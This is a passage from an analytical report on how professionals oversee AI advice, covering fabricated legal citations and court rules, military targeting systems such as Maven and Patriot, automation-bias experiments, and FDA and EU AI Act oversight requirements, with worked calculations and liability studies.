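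The database probably also exaggerates the share of errors that are easy to catch. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that when the database held about 1,800 cases, roughly 1,500 involved invented case law and 750 involved misrepresented case law. An opponent can expose an invented precedent with one search, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the argument.

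### What checking costs

Suppose an AI draft saves a lawyer three hours of writing and contains 20 citations. The net saving is

time saved on the draft − number of citations × time to check each

If each check takes two minutes, checking takes 40 minutes and she still saves 2 hours 20 minutes. If each takes ten minutes, checking takes 3 hours 20 minutes and she would have finished 20 minutes sooner without the AI. She breaks even at nine minutes per citation.

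A lawyer is tempted to skip the check when it would take longer than the penalty she expects for skipping it. Suppose 1% of the tool's citations are fake, half of the drafts containing a fake are caught, and the penalty for being caught is equivalent to 40 hours of work. A draft with 20 citations then has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of containing at least one fake, so the expected penalty is about 3 hours 40 minutes. Even the slow check takes slightly less time than that, so it is worth doing. If only 0.1% of the citations are fake, the expected penalty falls to 24 minutes, and a lawyer who thinks only of her own time will skip even the 40-minute check. Better tools can therefore make checking less common, although each fake citation still does the client and the court just as much harm.

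The time a check takes depends on the error:

| Possible error | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | One search in a legal database |
| The quotation is false | A search within the decision |
| The case doesn't support the point | Reading the relevant part of the decision |
| An important precedent is missing | Doing the research again |
| The argument harms the client | Knowing the law and the client's whole situation |

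The last two are the hardest to catch because no citation in the draft points to the problem. A lawyer can easily spend her effort on the first two and feel that she has checked the draft.

Lawyers can't rely on a model to check its own work. In a Louisiana case described by The Straits Times, a clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations. Separate checking software could further reduce the effort of simple checks. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that AI agents are getting better at this but still make too many mistakes, partly because they can't access all the case law. It also reports that free and low-cost models, which people without lawyers are likely to use, probably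 invent no fewer citations than before.

### What courts require

Courts mostly hold lawyers to their existing duty to take responsibility for what they sign. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. They had defended fake cases when challenged and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The Louisiana lawyer had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course.

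Some courts now ask for an explicit statement that citations have been checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a 2026 change to one US state's rules that requires filers to verify in their filings that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers only the easy checks, so a brief that omits the most important precedent would still comply.

The rules for judges are looser. Interim guidance that the US federal courts received on 31 July 2025 allows them to use and experiment with AI, and suggests they consider whether to disclose that use. Pakistan's Supreme Court tells judges to verify any references JudgeGPT gives them and to make the decision themselves.

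### Whether AI should draft or decide small cases

Judges are divided on AI in general. In the federal survey, about 43% were optimistic about its potential for the courts and 42% were concerned, according to Practice Source's *Lawsites Report*. After Neals announced his ban, other judges and law professors argued in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that courts would gain more by embracing the technology. In a judgment reported in Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency*, Justice Mansoor Ali Shah of Pakistan's Supreme Court called AI a promising way to reduce delays. But the same judgment holds that no tool, however advanced, should replace the human judge (CW Pakistan).

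Consistency is one argument for letting AI decide small disputes. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal and varied the precedents and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The model followed precedent, and sympathy for the defendant did not affect its decisions, whereas it did sway professional judges who had done the same experiment. Whether this favours the model depends on the dispute, since few people want sympathy to affect the calculation of a debt, but many would want a judge to consider it when deciding whether to evict a family.

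The Polish judges say that AI may help with mechanical work but must never decide cases. They object partly because the judgments they read were poor, and this objection will weaken as models improve. They are also concerned that automation leads to overconfidence, which applies to good models too, perhaps even more.

The Los Angeles debt cases offer evidence both for and against letting AI rule on requests for default judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the requirements that Worledge and colleagues audited, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Overworked human review is therefore a low standard to beat. But defendants respond in only 6% of the city's debt cases, so usually nobody would appeal if an AI wrongly ruled against a debtor. A court could reasonably let the AI send doubtful requests back to the collector, since wrongly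 returning one would mainly cause delay, and still require a person to approve every judgment against a debtor who hasn't appeared.

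## Decision support for military targeting

Unlike a wrong court judgment, which can be reopened, an air strike cannot be undone. The United States and some other countries that use AI to find targets have policies requiring human judgment over the use of force. How much these policies protect civilians depends on what the software has done before a person decides, and on what that person can still check.

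### From sensor to strike

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes US Army exercises in which soldiers practise finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to units that fire. The work involves five kinds of question:

| Step | Question | Kind of task | How anyone could check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
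| Detection | Is there a vehicle in this picture? | Perception | Look at the picture again |
| Identification | Is it a military vehicle, and whose? | Mostly perception | Get a closer picture or intercept signals |
| Nomination | Would destroying it help the operation? | Judgment | Commanders may reasonably disagree |
| Law and civilian harm | Is it a lawful target, and would the harm to civilians be excessive? | Judgment, based on facts about who is there | Investigate on the ground, if possible |
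| Approval | Should we attack now, with this weapon? | Judgment | Review the decision afterwards |

A correct detection can still lead to a wrongful death. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that AI detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He says they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the AI detected the vehicle correctly, but the people inside were wrongly judged to be a threat. The case would still count as a success in a test of detection accuracy.

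### What Maven shows its operators

The AI in that raid came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes how it works:

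1. The system gathers data such as drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, and shows them on one map. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels.
3. The user selects a target, and the system ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
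4. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Language models also let users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude provided these functions until the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove the model because of a dispute over limits on its use.

Maven is therefore both a perception tool and a decision support tool. The yellow box only identifies something in a picture, while the weapon ranking is meant for use after someone has decided to attack. Users can move from one to the other without changing programs, which saves time but also makes it easier to rush the questions about law and civilian harm that come in between.

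Probasco reports the best-known figure for Maven's efficiency. Using the system, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But the corps did this in exercises rather than in combat. The comparison also measures only how efficiently the staff processed targets, not whether they chose the right ones.

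Maven's use has grown quickly. CSIS reports that it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme by the end of the fiscal year (DefenseScoop, 2026). By September every US combatant command used it, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

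The public knows much less about how well Maven works. In earlier tests, it reportedly identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but the Pentagon has published no figures for the current system in combat. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026). The number of earlier strikes in Iraq and Syria that used its algorithms is classified. There are also no public figures on how often people reject its suggestions, how long they spend on each one, or how many of the targets they approve turn out to be wrong.

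### Patriot and Aegis

Air-defence crews have worked with automated advice for decades, and some of their worst mistakes are well documented. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare two American systems. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. Both can leave identification to the crew, identify objects automatically, recommend targets for the crew to engage, or fire unless a person stops them. The two services used these similar options differently:

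| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors help to identify each object, even when the system could do it alone |
| Training | Critics said it relied on "rote drills" | A manual warns that identification equipment may fail and makes the crew responsible |
| Best-known accident | Shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, killing three people | Shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people |

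During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Army preferred automatic operation because crews have very little time to respond to ballistic missiles. That reasoning was sound for missiles, but aircraft were far more common. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties.

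If each sortie passed one battery once and the software mistook only one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, it would report 41 aircraft as missiles and detect at most nine real missiles. At least 82% of its warnings would then be wrong. Crews trained to react fast and trust the system would have had little reason to expect so many false warnings.

Requiring a person to approve attacks did not prevent Patriot missile systems from firing on the wrong aircraft. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. Breaking Defense reports that the F-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced new measures to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

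The Aegis accident involved the opposite error. The system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's rules can build in either kind of bias. This is plausible, but two disasters can't show which approach is safer. The Navy manual they quote dates from 1991, so it isn't evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned by 1988. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) instead attributes both accidents to flawed procurement and software development, which left the systems badly suited to their users. If so, better training would solve only part of the problem.

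### Identifying aircraft with advice from an AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people use such advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

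In each of these rounds, the participant gave an answer and then usually received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI, whether that adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice, and more often when the adviser was well tested. They followed the human most when advisers were well tested, but followed the AI more when advisers were still being tested.

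Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's background in AI, a measure combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. After adjustment for other differences, people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time, those in the middle 25% and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, then recognize its limits as they learn more.

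These percentages mix good changes with bad ones. Among people who had done badly in practice and had little AI background, about half of the changes that affected accuracy corrected a mistake, and the rest introduced one. Among those who had also done badly but had more background, nearly 70% were corrections. This suggests that learning about AI can help people judge its advice, although the researchers didn't assign that background at random.

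Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary people could stand in for military personnel because the task was simple and junior staff would be the ones doing it. A later experiment gives reason to doubt this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. When the AI was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the civilians.

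The cadets had also done much better during practice (77% correct against 52%), but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. It may come from military training, the cadets' greater knowledge of AI, or the three years between the surveys. Studies of lay subjects therefore probably overestimate how often trained officers would follow wrong advice in a calm test, though the general pattern may still apply.

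The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates under-reliance. The number of trials behind it is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so people who kept an answer that the AI agreed with seem to be counted as rejecting the advice.

Even cadets are a limited substitute for officers at war. The cadets looked at one aircraft at a time, nobody would die if they were wrong, and the picture usually contained enough information to find the right answer. An officer reviewing a building on a target list may not have enough information to do so.

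### When many targets arrive at once

Army leaders hope that Maven will let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If the 20 people in the exercise cell did nothing but make these decisions, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

The actual pace in Iran left more time for review. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a day would take seven reviewers working around the clock. A large military can staff that, so a high number of strikes doesn't by itself rule out a careful check. But the military would have to use some of the staff time it saves on finding targets to review them.

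Time also helps only if the reviewer has the right information. The number of wrong targets that get through is

wrong targets proposed × (1 − v × c)

where v is the share of errors that the reviewer could discover from the available information, and c is the share of those that she catches. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, half of the errors are discoverable, and she catches 80% of those. She stops eight strikes and 12 go ahead. If haste halves her catch rate, 16 go ahead. But even a perfect reviewer with unlimited time would let ten through.

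Both problems seem to have contributed to the attack on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. Two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, cites officials familiar with an unreleased Pentagon inquiry:

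- By 2018 commercial satellite images showed a separate entrance, painted walls and a football field. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.
- Maven helped staff condense hours of work on target lists into minutes, and some people at Central Command expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence.
- The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

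Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This may accurately describe its contract, but the staff who expected Maven to catch old data were relying on a check nobody had assigned to it.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) puts more blame on officials. It relays a CNN report that the targeting platform did contain warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the inquiry's full report, but in both, human approval failed to stop the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

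Israel has used two systems in its war in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. The debate about these systems also began with the speed of approval, when early reports said that officers had only seconds to approve each target from Lavender. The Israeli military has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and says that analysts must examine each target independently.

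Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that officers approved targets in seconds were probably wrong. On their reading, the results reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike. If that is right, giving the approving officer more time would change little. Commanders would have to require more certainty and accept that more real fighters would escape.

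### Why feedback is poor

A targeting officer may get no reliable evidence of whether it was right to strike or reject a target. After a strike, a drone can usually show whether the missile hit the building, but often not who was inside or whether they were fighters. The attack may destroy the evidence, and investigators may be unable to reach the place safely. If the officer rejects a target, nobody may ever learn whether it was a real one. A bail judge at least finds out what happens to the people she releases.

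Estimates of civilian deaths in Somalia show how large the uncertainty can be. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, estimates in *US Forces in Somalia* that American operations there since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians. US forces confirm five. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, whose sources can mistake fighters for civilians, while the military may have seen the victims only from the air.

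Official answers can also come late. US Africa Command denied for a year that an April 2018 strike had killed civilians, then admitted it, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* (2018). The command has since stopped sharing casualty figures and assessments of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review of the Barisha attack after journalists investigated it, but never released the results.

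Developers therefore lack the known answers that improved face recognition. If they train a model on past approvals instead, it learns what officers approved, including their mistakes. Minab is unusual because the building was openly a school and investigators could identify the missile fragments. A wrongly chosen house or car may never be recorded as an error.

### Whether these tools reduce civilian harm

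Supporters have some good arguments. Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven, says staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A system that gathers the data could leave more time for checking who is at a site. It can also show civilians and no-strike zones on the same map as the target. If the *Vincennes* crew had trusted their computer, they would have spared nearly 300 people. After Minab, Palantir added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool had already found anomalies.

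These are reasons to think AI could reduce harm, but there is no public evidence that Maven has done so. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US military introduced Maven's AI there in December 2017. This doesn't establish that the AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed. But it is evidence against any claim that the technology brought an obvious improvement.

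A tool can also make each strike safer and still lead to more deaths, because

total civilian harm = number of strikes × average harm per strike

CSIS describes the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran as ten times what was possible before Maven. If a tool halved the civilian harm per strike but a military carried out ten times as many strikes, total civilian harm would be five times as high. Striking faster may shorten a war, in which case the total would rise by less or even fall, but nobody has shown that this happened in Iran.

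A military could use exercises to test part of the case for these tools. It could add schools and hospitals with outdated records to the target lists, then count how many its staff approve with and without the AI, and at different speeds. US border officials similarly used covert testers to find out whether officers caught impostors. This would measure one important kind of error against a known answer, which is rarely available in combat.

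## What regulators require of AI that advises professionals

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover targeting software such as Maven. Regulators have more influence over AI in medicine and, in Europe, over AI in policing and the courts. American and European rules both rely heavily on professionals being able to check and reject the software's advice.

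### When American law treats software as a medical device

A company that sells a medical device in the United States has to meet the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which often include getting clearance before sale. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision support out of the definition of a device. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the software has to meet four conditions:

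1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or recommends options to a health professional for prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

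The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the independent-review condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and flag any missing or unexpected data. Developers may use another method if it also satisfies the condition.

The FDA also considers urgency. A doctor who must act within minutes probably can't review the basis for a recommendation, and the agency notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it reads only ordinary hospital records. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives another example. The agency doesn't intend to apply the device rules to a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart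 trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would apply them if the same tool predicted risk over the next 24 hours.

### What changed from 2022

In 2022, the FDA interpreted the law as requiring software to offer a list of options, which developers found awkward when only one option made medical sense. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency has kept this interpretation but will no longer enforce the device rules against a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a tool may now recommend one specific antibiotic. The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so developers have to guess when the policy applies.

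The agency also moved its objection to urgent uses from the third condition to the fourth, which makes little practical difference. It now puts more emphasis on showing doctors the most important information first, because a long technical explanation can leave the AI's advice as hard to review as no explanation would.

The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency took the unusual step of making these changes without first asking for public comment. Covington considers them helpful clarifications rather than major deregulation. The guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one possible method of producing a recommendation.

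### A mammogram reader and a drug adviser

The table applies the conditions to software like that in the Swedish screening trial and to a tool that ranks drugs for atrial fibrillation.

| Condition | Mammogram reader | Drug adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Fails, because it analyses an X-ray | Meets it, if the diagnosis comes from a written report |
| Medical information | Fails, because its input is an image | Meets it |
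| Recommendations to a professional | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output | Meets it with a ranked list of options |
| Independent review | Makes no difference, because it is already a device | Depends on what the developer shows the doctor |

The drug adviser would also be a device if it read the heart trace itself, and it could be one if it explained too little. The FDA describes two tools that rank approved treatments using a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer tool isn't a device because it gives doctors the full study reports and identifies those that best match the patient, whereas the depression tool is one because it does neither.

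The FDA regulates the mammogram software, even though a biopsy or a cancer registry can often show whether it was right. Drug-advice software can go on sale without the agency reviewing its accuracy, and its advice is much harder to check against outcomes. A doctor can look at the X-ray herself, and a guideline may not settle which drug suits a patient with several illnesses. Both points weaken the defence that she can compare a drug recommendation with a guideline and the patient's record but can't retrace how software turned an X-ray into a score. A hospital shouldn't take exemption from the device rules as evidence that a tool works.

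Device status doesn't guarantee strong evidence either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these devices, 24% had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the studies were randomised trials.

Language models are the hardest products to classify. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that they fail the independent-review condition because a model's explanation of its advice is generated text, not a record of how it reached the advice. Its citations may also be invented, or real but irrelevant. This is a good reason not to accept the explanation by itself, but the FDA's examples focus on whether a doctor can check a recommendation against its sources and the patient's facts. A model that links each suggestion to the right passage of a guideline might meet the condition, if the doctor has time to read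 the passage. The FDA hasn't settled the question. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way.

European law is stricter about treatment advice. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment is by default a class IIa (medium-risk) device, and is placed in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The drug adviser would therefore usually count as a medical device in Europe, even if it explained its advice well.

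### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine, policing, border control and the courts. Article 14 covers human oversight. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

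- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

If a tool only advises, the last two powers are easy to provide, because nothing happens until the professional acts. Making sure the professional knows when to doubt the tool is much harder. The law requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but a company that tries to do this with a warning and a training video might not prevent the bias. Participants in the face-matching experiments knew that the software sometimes erred, and they still accepted some of its wrong answers.

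### Two people for one face

*Article 14 Human Oversight* has an additional rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a watch-list. It forbids any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified, according to a recital of the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. It doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is who he claims to be.

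Two checks help less than one might expect if both people find the same faces confusing. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But suppose a fifth of false matches are close lookalikes that fool each checker 90% of the time, while the rest fool each checker 15% of the time. Each still confirms 30% overall, but both now confirm

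0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 18%

That is twice as many. Face searches select lookalikes, so the second calculation is probably more realistic. Two officers comparing photographs also won't discover that the suspect was at work in another state unless they look for other evidence.

The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under European or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most important users of remote identification, so national parliaments could remove the check in many of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

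### When the European rules start

These duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice
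- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. A system already on the market when the article starts to apply will generally be subject to the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply. This exemption could discourage a company from improving an old product. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that organisations using high-risk systems will still have to ensure that the people overseeing them are competent.

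### Whether people use their power to override well

The power to override a system improves decisions only if people override the right outputs. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 wrong. Two overseers each override 50 answers:

| | Careful overseer | Poor overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Correct answers overridden | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left at the end | 20 | 90 |

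The good and the poor overseer both override 5% of answers, and both could meet every item on a checklist about their powers, but the poor one leaves more errors than the system would have made alone. This is a realistic worry, because the US border agency removed its officers' power to overrule a mismatch, and clinical officers in Nairobi often departed from good advice.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. A cheaper experiment is to plant known errors among ordinary cases and count how many the overseer catches. Measuring the catch rate to within a margin of error m takes at most about 1 / m² planted errors, or about 100 for a margin of 10 percentage points. In real work, someone would have to reveal each planted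 error before it affected anyone.

More accurate systems may also be harder to oversee. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that accuracy makes people trust a system, and that people who trust it are less likely to notice its failures. This is plausible, but a more accurate system can still lead to better decisions. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and the overseer catches half of the errors, errors remain in 5% of cases. If a better system is wrong in 2% of cases and the overseer catches only a tenth of the errors, errors remain in 1.8% of cases, even though oversight now corrects only 0.2% of cases instead of 5%.

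Critics also worry that oversight duties shift blame from the developer to the professional. The developer can supply instructions and a way to override the system, then argue after an accident that the professional should have used them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how closely a person followed the instructions will matter when a harm is investigated. Blaming the professional seems unfair if she had hundreds of cases to review and no practical way to find the error.

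Supporters reply that Article 14 places the design duty on the provider, and that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with enough training and authority. IAPP also reports that oversight isn't meant to deal with every risk. The Act separately requires risk management and an appropriate level of accuracy. The FDA could answer that it regulates urgent tools because it doesn't trust doctors to catch the tools' errors in time. These replies are convincing about what the rules are meant to do, but whether the rules protect the professional depends on whether courts ask if she had the time and information to catch the error.

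### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

A radiologist who overrules an AI may have to defend that decision in a malpractice case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain:

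| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| The AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |
| The AI missed it too, with its error rate given | about 33% |

The error rate in the last row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. The researchers think many people assume AI is always right and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn it isn't. A hospital should therefore keep figures on its own tools. For example, a doctor sued for dismissing one of the sepsis alerts in Michigan could tell the jury that only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

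The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants each read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case, in both of which the radiologist made the same mistake. Nearly 75% of those told that she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, thought she had failed in her duty, compared with 53% of those told that she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. A first reading without the AI also gives the hospital a record of her independent opinion, but reading every scan twice could use up the time that the AI was supposed to save.

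These results help explain why liability may push experts to defer. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans that look normal to the radiologist, and 10 of the patients have a bleed. If she dismisses all the flags, she misses 10 bleeds. If two of those lead to lawsuits and she has a 75% chance of losing each, she can expect to lose 1.5 cases. If she orders another test for everyone, 990 patients are tested needlessly, but few are likely to sue her for it. Catching 10 bleeds may well justify the tests, but a radiologist worried about lawsuits would order them even if it didn't. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, makes a similar point, adding that patients bear the anxiety of follow-up tests and that everyone pays through higher healthcare costs.

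Training radiologists about automation bias won't remove their incentive to defer to the AI, because they may defer even when they fully expect it to be wrong. But experts don't always defer. The Swedish radiologists recalled fewer than half of the women in the riskiest group.

### Following or rejecting treatment advice

Legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would deter doctors from following unusual treatment advice from AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed medical experts strongly influence malpractice cases.

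Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed by her chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision, from 1 to 7:

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public | German public | German doctors |
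|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Whichever dose a doctor gave, it scored higher on average when the AI had recommended it. Among Americans, the standard dose scored 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had recommended the unusual one. The unusual dose scored 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it, so agreement with the AI raised the score by about 0.4 points for either dose. In the German samples, agreement also raised all four averages, by 0.07 to 0.76 points, but two of those differences could be due to chance.

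Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that participants found it equally reasonable to accept or reject unusual advice. This is fairly convincing for the two public samples but less so for the 248 German doctors, whose results are compatible with a gap of up to 0.67 points in favour of accepting the advice. The study also used a single story in which the patient had already come to harm, and it collected ratings rather than verdicts.

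The Kentucky ruling on arrests based on an uncorroborated match shows that deferring to AI can create a legal risk in policing. Juries may also become less impressed by AI as they hear about more of its errors.

### What studies should report

Two reporting guidelines help readers judge whether a study of medical AI applies to their own hospital. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers early, small studies in which clinicians use a system with real patients. Researchers who follow it describe the users and their training, how the system fits into the work, how often and why users departed from its advice, what went wrong, and any changes to the system during the study. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, covers randomised trials. Researchers who follow it report the exact version of the system, how they handled unusable inputs, what skills users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and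 an analysis of errors.

Many results in the earlier sections would be hard to interpret without these details. For example, readers need to know what happened to the mammograms that the software in the Swedish trial couldn't analyse, and that engineers sped up the Nairobi software during its first rollout. Researchers can follow the guidelines and still run a weak study, but readers will see the weaknesses more easily.

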